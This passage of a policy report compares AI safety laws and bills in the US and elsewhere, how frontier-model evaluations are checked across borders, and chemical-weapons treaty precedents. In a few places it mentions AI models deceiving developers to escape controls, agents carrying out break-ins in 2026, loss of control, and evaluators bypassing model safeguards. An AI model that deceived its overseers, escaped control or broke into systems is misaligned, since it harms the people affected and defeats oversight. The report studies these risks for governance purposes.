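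A catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it, would be even harder to prove. A high benchmark score is some evidence of expert-level knowledge, but it does not show that a user could turn that knowledge into a weapon, that an attack would harm more than 50 people, or that the same information was unavailable elsewhere. The state would rarely need to prove all this, because creating the risk is not itself a violation. It might need to if the company had publicly denied the risk, but SB 53 protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

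The Attorney General must also find out that something is wrong. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In the example, someone inside the company would probably have to reveal that the promised security was missing.

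### Incidents that nobody has to report

Casualties matter more in the rules on incidents. Under SB 53, stolen model weights or a loss of control over a model count as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or is injured. Harm on the scale of a catastrophe also counts. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can count without any injury if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

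The state definition leaves out some serious warning signs. A break-in like those by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 would not meet it unless the break-in injured someone or caused catastrophic damage. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, counts any loss of control over a frontier model and would give the developer 72 hours to report it.

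### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally had wider coverage than SB 53. It included distilled models, which developers train to reproduce much of a larger model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost, but it also set a minimum compute cost of $100 million. Maldonado describes how amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language. A distilled model that retains dangerous abilities could therefore fall below the compute threshold.

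The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same compute threshold and takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it also requires large developers to undergo an annual independent audit, and the law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first state law to do so. Audits partly address ARI's objection, because an outsider would look for problems even if nobody had leaked anything. But if the company in the example had promised only to keep risk "acceptable", an auditor would have little to test when checking whether it had kept that promise.

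California has no such requirement. A separate law creates a voluntary system of government-approved auditors, with criteria due in May 2027 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend options for mandatory verification, embedded auditors and kill switches. No California law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release (Moses, 2026).

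### What it would take to stop a model

Three federal proposals would go further, each creating a regulator in the Commerce Department and letting the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Anthropic has circulated a fourth proposal, and none of the four is law.

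| Proposal | Ground for keeping a model off the market | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | It fails government safety standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | It has not received approval | New regulator |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | It presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | It poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above a stated level | Federal court |

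The SAFE AI Act comes closest to blocking a model for its capabilities. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal or external use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The bill includes a separate emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That power would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

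The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released, so the government would not have to prove that a model was dangerous to keep it off the market. The company in the example could not release its model until the regulator approved it, even if the model's virology score had been low.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act uses both expected harm and imminent risk. Licensed outside verifiers would assess whether the largest developers had reduced risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A more useful model could therefore carry more risk. Suppose two models each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people, for an expected toll of one death a year. If one is expected to save 100 lives a year by speeding up medical research, it would meet the standard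 on these figures. The other would fail if it had no comparable benefit.

If a model failed this assessment, the verifier would recommend corrections and the developer would have to explain its response, but the failure alone would not block the model. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Verifiers who found such a risk would have to refer the matter within 72 hours. The Secretary's order could be narrow, for example allowing only vetted users to ask biology questions.

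"Imminent" may be a weaker condition than it sounds. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of harm, and an imminent one as "present or impending". On a literal reading, the chance of harm must exist now, but the harm itself need not be close. The Secretary could then act against a model able to help terrorists before any had tried to use it. A court might read "imminent" more strictly.

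### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's proposal became public when Politico obtained it in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the proposal would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

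The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that a federal court would interpret those words. The Commerce Department would have to petition the court for an order, and the court would give no deference to the department or to outside evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The court would have to consider how the order would hurt the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

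In the virology example, a judge would have to decide whether a test score and any other evidence established an imminent risk. Court review would protect a company from an official who misused the power, but it would also cause delay, which matters most for open-weight models.

Evaluators could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

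Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's policies sensible, and the company's head of federal affairs later said that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

The original FRONTIER Act would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its effect on state laws made it harmful overall. None of the three current congressional proposals would override stronger state laws.

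### Too late or too early

One objection to defining danger by deaths and damage is that regulators will wait for the harm to happen before they act. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory vetting before release. He accepts that AI-enabled catastrophes are still theoretical, but points out that the capabilities already exist, especially in hacking.

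The objection applies only partly to SB 53. Its definition concerns the risk of mass casualties, and developers must publish frameworks and reports before anyone is hurt. But the incident rules mostly apply only after injury or large losses, and the state cannot stop a release.

ARI and other advocacy groups object more to who sets the standard. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and its co-signatories asked for mandatory, government-written standards and independent audits. Bailey's defence of transparency does not fully answer this objection, because transparency can show that a company has set a weak threshold, but the state has no violation to punish if the company complies with it.

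The R Street Institute's *America’s AI future lies in the hands of California’s governor* makes the opposite objection, that California's rules are too precautionary. It argues that developers should work freely and regulators should step in when specific, concrete risks emerge. This approach is reasonable for harms small enough to learn from, but it works badly for an engineered epidemic, where the first clear evidence could be the catastrophe itself. The hacking incidents of 2026 have already provided some of the concrete evidence that R Street asks for.

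### A threshold that will cover more models

Critics also object that compute thresholds will eventually burden small firms. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 88 million chip-hours at the rated speed of an Nvidia A100 chip. At $1 an hour, it would cost $88 million. If the price of computing halved every two years, it would cost $22 million after four years, which many more companies could afford. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Maldonado.

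California's revenue threshold addresses much of this objection. A small developer above the compute threshold must publish basic information about its model and report critical incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The drawback is that this exemption applies even if the model is dangerous. The July FRONTIER text has a similar gap, because a "large" developer must have had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. A laboratory that spent $2 billion and sold nothing would not qualify, though the emergency power would still apply to it.

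Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI write and regularly update a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks in these laws. She argues that compute thresholds cover harmless models but miss capable ones distilled from larger models.

Her proposal would match the law more closely to its purpose, but she wants the definition both to track dangerous capabilities and to cover relatively few models, and these aims can conflict. If 200 models could each help someone start an epidemic, a definition based on danger should cover all of them. A definition limited to the few most advanced models would have the same weakness as the EU's relative standard, because a dangerous model could leave the category when better ones appeared.

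A changing definition would also be harder for developers to predict, as would the index proposed for the EU. CAISI could use compute to decide which models to test and capabilities to decide which models need safeguards, as Heim and Koessler suggest.

The July FRONTIER text would allow less adjustment than this. An official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds to exempt models that had proved harmless, but could not lower them to cover a dangerous model trained with less compute because of better algorithms.

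The bill is more flexible about tests. Verifiers would propose their own benchmarks when they applied for a licence and explain how they would keep them current. They could lose the licence if new technology made their methods obsolete. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom supports the bill, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that accountable, competing verifiers will work better than fixed rules. The bill would let verifiers replace a saturated test without an act of Congress, but two verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same model because they used different tests.

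## Checking and disputing AI test results across borders

Under most of the American proposals, an official or a judge would settle a disagreement about a model, and the developer would have to comply. Nobody has that authority in a dispute between two countries. A government that doubts a foreign test result can repeat the test, accept the result or reject it, and the type of trigger affects how hard the test is to repeat.

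### Repeating a score

To check a score, a foreign authority needs the same model version, questions, harness and budget (the tokens, time and attempts the model gets). If any of these differs, a different score does not prove the first tester wrong.

Published scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o differ on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The Joint Research Centre's study for the EU lists 73.5%, while Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives 65.6% for the November 2024 version. If a treaty set its trigger at 70%, GPT-4o would exceed it by the European figure but not by the Chinese one.

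On GPQA-diamond, the hard science test, the European figure was lower than Shanghai's, at 43.9% compared with 50.0%. The testers may have used different model versions, prompts, or both. Combining several tests makes such differences matter less. If Shanghai's figures replaced the European ones on the three tests that both used, GPT-4o's score on the proposed EU index would rise by only 0.07.

Two authorities that agree on all the test conditions can rerun the test and compare their records question by question to find where the results diverge. They first need a common procedure, but consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI.

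### Repeating an outcome

An outcome threshold is much harder to check than a benchmark score. The foreign authority needs comparable volunteers, a laboratory, several months and approval from its own ethics board. It also has to use the same baseline, which is difficult because people in two countries may use different search engines, read different languages and have access to different chatbots.

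Suppose two countries test the same model on the same laboratory task, and the threshold for regulation is a gain of five percentage points in novices' success rate. In the first country, 6% of novices succeed without the model and 12% with it. In the second, where students get more practical training at school, the figures are 15% and 18%. The first country concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, and the second concludes that it has not, even though both may have run their trials correctly.

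Some of the information needed to check a test result is dangerous to share. To choose a realistic task, experts have to identify the steps that usually stop people from making a weapon, and governments have good reason to keep those steps secret. A foreign authority might therefore learn that novices completed more "critical steps" with a model, but not which steps they were.

American guidance on this kind of measurement is still a draft. NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* in November 2026, with comments open until 22 February.

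Even two governments that accept the same data can disagree about whether the uplift is "meaningful". Another trial would make the estimate more precise, but they would still have to agree on how much uplift is acceptable.

### What open weights change

If a model's weights are public, a foreign authority can download them and use a digital fingerprint of the files to confirm that it has the same model as everyone else. It can run the model on computers it controls, so the developer can't change the model during the test, see the questions or withdraw access. The authority can also remove the safeguards and measure what an attacker could get from the model.

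With a closed model, the authority depends on the developer for all of this. The developer might update the model between two tests, and secret questions may not stay secret if the authority sends them through the developer's servers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

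Open weights help less with checking an outcome threshold, because the authority still has to recruit volunteers and agree on a baseline. But they guarantee that a trial lasting several months uses the same version of the model throughout.

### Three joint exercises

A network of government institutes in nine countries and the EU has made the main attempt to test models across borders. It was founded as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has published three joint testing exercises. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, on testing models in different languages, and the network presented it in Paris in February 2025 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025).

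The third joint exercise tested AI agents, and every member except the United States took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the one on hacking.

Singapore's strand used 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. The members translated them from English into eight languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore ran the main tests on two models, a large closed one and a smaller open one, while France and South Korea ran their own variations. Two other AI models judged the results, and people from the participating countries checked them.

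The same task was not always equally hard in every language. The smaller model's developer claimed support for only three of the nine languages (English, French and Hindi). On some harmless but ambiguous tasks, the scoring rules counted an agent's inability to use its tools properly as a failure. A low pass rate in Telugu could therefore mean either that the model was unsafe or that it had not understood the task. Because the tools were code, the members also had to discuss which parts to translate. They decided to follow each language's usual coding practice as far as possible.

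The countries also had to agree on what counted as safe behaviour. A refusal was a pass if the user had asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, but a failure if the request was harmless. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that judging a task's intent can be subjective. If one country considers a request suspicious and another considers it ordinary, they will give the same refusal opposite marks.

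Test results also depend on how the pass rate is calculated. In the exercise, it was the number of passes divided by the number of all tasks, including those that nobody could assess because of a technical fault. If a model passed 60 of the 79 fraud tasks and nine others broke down, its pass rate would be 76% by this formula, but 86% without the broken tasks. The exercise's figure for how often the AI judges disagreed with people did exclude such cases.

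Seah and colleagues say the exercise was mainly meant to improve testing methods, not to measure the models. That makes it useful preparation for a shared trigger, but nobody has yet used the network to decide whether a particular model meets one.

### Taking part without being able to check

A country that contributes to a joint test may still be unable to repeat it. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks and the tools for them, translated material into Kiswahili and marked results, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran any of the models. They consider Kenya's larger role progress, since it had only marked results in an earlier exercise, but say this does not show whether Kenya could have carried out the evaluation alone.

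Adan and colleagues coded each member's role in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran its models, so the same few countries controlled both the rules and the equipment. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), but Adan and colleagues classify its role as running tests that others had designed.

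Countries in Kenya's position lack the computing power, access to models and steady funding they would need to dispute a result. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing resources. The right to challenge an international trigger would be of little use to most members unless someone paid for the second test.

### American tests of DeepSeek

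The United States has tested Chinese models on its own. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told CAISI to evaluate them, and CAISI published its first results in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common method to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

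The announcement combined these measurements with politics. It quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI also reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Beijing could challenge a hacking score by rerunning the test, but it would be unlikely to accept an American agency's list of inaccurate narratives.

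The second evaluation gave more detail about its methods. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in five fields. It ran the model on rented cloud chips with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-diamond result to make sure that it had set the model up correctly. These are some of the scores:

| Benchmark | Content | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
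|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |

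DeepSeek's results suggested that V4 was about as capable as leading American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put the gap at eight months. The table shows why they disagree. V4 matches or nearly matches Opus 4.6 on the science and mathematics tests but is far behind on the last three.

To combine the test results, CAISI used a method similar to that of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but assumed for simplicity that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. It then converted the models' estimated abilities to a scale on which a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task.

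V4 scored 800 on this scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

### How DeepSeek could dispute the result

DeepSeek could object that CAISI chose the tests. CAISI answers that it committed to the set before seeing any results, whereas DeepSeek selected the benchmarks in its own report. This is a good defence against the charge of picking tests that V4 would fail, but a different set chosen just as honestly could give a different gap. CAISI also gave each of the five fields equal weight, so a regulator who cared mainly about hacking would calculate a different figure from the same data.

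Results from the private tests are harder to dispute. V4's poor results on them might mean that practice on similar questions raised its public scores, or that V4 is weaker at this kind of work. DeepSeek can't investigate either explanation for PortBench without seeing the tasks, which CAISI has not released. A neutral laboratory could hold the questions and test models for both sides, but both governments would have to trust it.

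CAISI acknowledges that its harness affects the results. Its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, software and token budgets. CAISI used the same budgets and software for every model, which makes the comparison fairer. But V4 scored 74%, so whether it met a fixed trigger of 75% could depend on who ran the test.

Some of the evaluation's results were unfavourable to American companies. In 2025 CAISI had reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in 2026 it found V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. This is some evidence that the agency reports what it measures, regardless of what the Commerce Secretary says about it.

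A second government has since measured the gap in hacking ability. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes AISI's finding that V4 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed like leading closed models released four to seven months before them. On 70 short hacking tasks, V4 performed between GPT-5, released about eight months before V4, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. CAISI had compared V4 to GPT-5 across all five fields, so the two agencies' results are closer than the figures "four to seven months" and "eight months" make them appear.

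The size of the gap would matter under the EU's AI Act, where a model's classification can depend on whether it matches the most advanced ones. DeepSeek's figures are better evidence than CAISI's that V4 belongs in that class. A company that advertises its model as nearly equal to the best would find it awkward to tell a regulator that the model is eight months behind.

### A joint test of Kimi K3

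In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Moonshot AI had launched it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The agencies released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

They concluded that K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models (average) |
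|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: score for progress towards exploiting 41 browser flaws | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench: flaws used to run the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 |
| TLO: average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The American average in the first row comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, which notes that the American models are unnamed.

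K3 also completed the whole TLO attack in one of ten attempts. Under the trigger proposed by Anterola and colleagues, that single success would have meant K3 needed safeguards before its weights became public. The agencies found that its existing safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The same assessment can therefore support headlines that K3 is well behind its rivals and that it has crossed a danger threshold, because the threshold depends on a fixed task rather than on how other models perform.

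China could check only part of this assessment. Anyone with K3's weights can rerun it on ExploitBench, which is public. But the agencies tested the American models with their safeguards disabled, and the public versions have them enabled. To repeat those tests, a laboratory in Beijing would have to know which models were used and persuade the developers to provide the same versions. Before K3's weights were available, even the two agencies could run only some of their tests on it because of how it was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

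Foreign governments can't study Washington's general procedure for testing AI models. The White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 but had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

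### Red and yellow lines in Shanghai

A Chinese framework tries to connect outcomes to tests. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published it in 2025. It is not Chinese law. A red line in the framework is an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line is an early-warning indicator, based on a specific way that the outcome could come about. The two lines create three zones:

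- **Green:** the developer can release the model in the normal way and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release.
- **Red:** the developer must suspend development, release or both until it has reduced the risk.

The framework sets its red and yellow lines by considering where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it and what the model enables them to do. A benchmark measures only the last. The red line resembles an outcome threshold, while the yellow line is closer to a task that testers can set.

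The laboratory tests hacking ability in two ways. In "capture the flag" challenges, the model must break into a server and find hidden text, which shows how much it could help a human attacker with individual skills. In the other tests, the model must analyse a weakness and develop a working attack by itself.

Suppose, for example, that the yellow line describes a criminal with little training who uses an AI agent to take over a small company's network. A model that finds a vulnerable computer but can't exploit it stays in the green zone. Its successor completes the attack in several simulated networks, so it moves to yellow. The developer then limits the hacking tools to vetted customers. To put a model in the red zone, the evaluators would also have to judge whether attackers could cause intolerable damage despite real defences, which the simulation does not measure.

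In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab reported results for 18 Chinese, American and European models. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. For biological and chemical weapons, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone. It left the classification open and called for more detailed study. Anthropic's policy at the time, by contrast, required stronger safeguards when the company could not rule out a danger.

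In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the results in February with models available by the end of January, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They expanded their test of autonomous attacks to 32 simulated environments. On the Cybench challenges, models quickly solved easy and medium tasks but consistently failed those that needed long-term planning or complex reverse engineering. The models often succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their mistakes.

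Those findings were soon outdated. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of TLO, which requires long-term planning. Liu and colleagues also found that newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones, and that training data could make a model dishonest on other subjects even if only 1% to 5% of the examples were flawed. Their overview lists the dangers without assigning zones, whereas the 2025 overview gave a zone for nearly every test. This makes it harder to tell whether any model had changed zones.

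The laboratory and CAISI both use Inspect, open-source testing software from the UK's AISI, so an American and a Chinese tester could exchange test code fairly easily. Their access to models is unequal, however, because CAISI can run DeepSeek's weights on computers of its choice, while a Chinese laboratory testing Claude or GPT normally has to use the versions on sale, with the companies' safeguards in place.

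### Seoul and Beijing

Several international texts from 2024 are worded in terms of outcomes. At the Seoul summit in May, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies would choose the thresholds themselves, with advice from governments and others where appropriate.

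Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a separate statement in Seoul, which China did not sign. One danger the statement named was a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons.

Two months earlier, Chinese and Western scientists had agreed in Beijing on five red lines. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval and help, seek undue power, substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses, or consistently mislead their makers and regulators about these abilities. The scientists were more specific than the companies because they stated what must not happen. But they could not bind any company or government, and they gave no numbers either.

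The texts agree on which dangers matter. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control also appear in the EU's code, California's law and the Shanghai framework. People in rival countries wrote these lists, so the overlap is good evidence of real agreement.

They agree less about the threshold. Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended network without human help. A ransomware attack on a company with such a network could cause it serious financial losses, so a strict reader could say that K3 crosses the Beijing red line. A more lenient reader could require losses on a national scale, or success against a network with active defenders. Both readings fit the word "serious", and "meaningfully" and "substantially" are just as open to interpretation in the wording about biology. Governments can agree to such wording partly because it doesn't yet commit them to a decision about any particular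 model.

Vague wording is less of a problem if crossing the threshold has mild consequences. Governments might agree to hold a meeting whenever one of them thinks a model gives "meaningful" help to terrorists, but they would want a much more exact definition before agreeing to stop a company's training run.

### The proposal from Finland and Norway

The leaders of Finland and Norway published the newest proposal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on 21 September. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

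The call doesn't define those thresholds or say who would decide whether a model had crossed one. It also doesn't say whether the institution could test models itself or would rely on national institutes. If it relied on them, members without their own facilities would be in Kenya's position.

The first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, which belong to the testing network, but not the UK, France, Japan, South Korea or the United States, which are also members. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. By 25 September there were 26, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), and neither the United States nor China had joined. Developers in those two countries make most of the models an inspector would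 want to test.

In November, governments and large AI companies meeting in Paris pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Finland's president took part by video (Teige, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*, 2026). Norway plans to make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector, *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*, 2026). As of early December, the proposed institution appears to have gone no further than the call to explore it.

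## Precedents from chemical weapons, nuclear tests and computer exports

AI triggers are too new for anyone to know how well they will work over decades, but governments have run three older regimes long enough to judge them. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a general ban with lists of chemicals. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped the size of nuclear tests, and American export controls on computers used a performance threshold that officials kept raising.

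### A ban by purpose and lists for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements it. Article II counts every toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, industry or protection against chemical attack. The type and quantity must also fit that purpose. A chemical is toxic if its action on living things can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm.

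This ban by purpose, known as the general-purpose criterion, resembles an outcome threshold because it describes an effect rather than naming substances. An annex to the treaty lists chemicals in three "schedules". Schedule 1 is for chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or their ingredients, while the chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3 also have considerable peaceful uses. The schedules determine what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely check, but the ban also covers chemicals that aren't listed.

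| | Ban by purpose | Schedule 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any toxic chemical that someone intends to use for harm | Named chemicals and chemical families |
| Governments' duties | Never make, keep or use such weapons, and destroy any they have | Describe each facility, declare its activities every year and report transfers to other countries |
| Inspectors' powers | Collect samples when a government asks for help; investigate alleged use or carry out a "challenge inspection" when a member requests it | Visit declared facilities and compare what they find with the declarations |

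OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) details the duties in the last column. A government must declare a new Schedule 1 facility at least 180 days before the facility starts work. If inspectors find undeclared work with a listed chemical, they record it and ask the government to correct its declaration. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine is exempt.

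### The Novichok agents

The Soviet Union developed the nerve agents called Novichoks during the Cold War, but the original schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention omitted them. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but did not try to have them listed because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of weapon.

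In March 2018 someone used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. A woman in a nearby town died that summer after spraying herself with the agent from a discarded perfume bottle. The attack breached the treaty even though the agent was not on Schedule 1, because the treaty's ban by purpose covers any chemical used to poison people.

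Changing the list took much longer. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes how Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two broad families of Novichoks in October 2018. Russia, which denied any involvement in the Salisbury attack, made its own proposal a month later. The OPCW's Executive Council backed the first proposal and rejected the second. After objections, both went to the full membership, which adopted them in November 2019, once Russia had dropped a group of chemicals that the OPCW's staff considered unsuitable for Schedule 1. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack, and were the first amendment to the treaty's schedules.

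The two sides also disagreed about how broad an entry should be. Kelle estimates that the joint proposal covered at least 300 billion possible molecules, while Russia's versions of the same two families covered seven. Russia objected that such broad families might include substances of fairly low toxicity. But a short list is easy to evade, since a chemist can make an unlisted weapon by slightly altering a listed molecule.

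That problem arose within 11 weeks. On 20 August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill in Russia and was soon in a Berlin hospital. Germany asked the OPCW for help, and a team supervised the collection of his blood and urine samples there. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020), published a month later, says two laboratories found a poison that resembled chemicals in two of the new entries but was not itself on any schedule.

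Navalny died in prison in 2024. In the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), the five governments concluded from laboratory samples that the frog toxin epibatidine had very probably killed him. They reported Russia to the OPCW for breaching the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention bans using any poison to kill a prisoner, so they did not need to show that epibatidine was on a list.

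A ban based on purpose is harder to enforce than to apply. In October 2021 the United Kingdom and 44 other members formally asked Russia four questions about the 2020 poisoning. Russia replied with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's account, did not address them. Members could have requested a challenge inspection, but Kelle thought they had decided not to escalate. He also doubted that an inspection would have proved who was responsible.

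Inspectors can also lose evidence when a chemical is listed late. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that governments need not declare facilities they have already dismantled. Britain accused Russia of the Salisbury attack, and a month later Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks originated.

### What the convention suggests for AI triggers

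An AI law could copy this structure by tying its main duty to an outcome threshold and keeping a separate list of benchmarks that developers must run and report. A high score on a listed test would trigger an inspection, but a low score would not exempt a developer if other evidence showed its model gave novices meaningful help with a weapon. Regulators could then replace a saturated test without leaving a gap in the law, as long as someone had the power to investigate models the tests missed.

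The comparison is weaker on evidence, because an AI model's score depends on the harness (the software used to run the test), while a molecule has the same structure in every laboratory. The OPCW's laboratories must also pass regular proficiency tests to keep their status, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains. In the Salisbury case, they confirmed the British identification of the chemical, so the remaining dispute was about who had used it.

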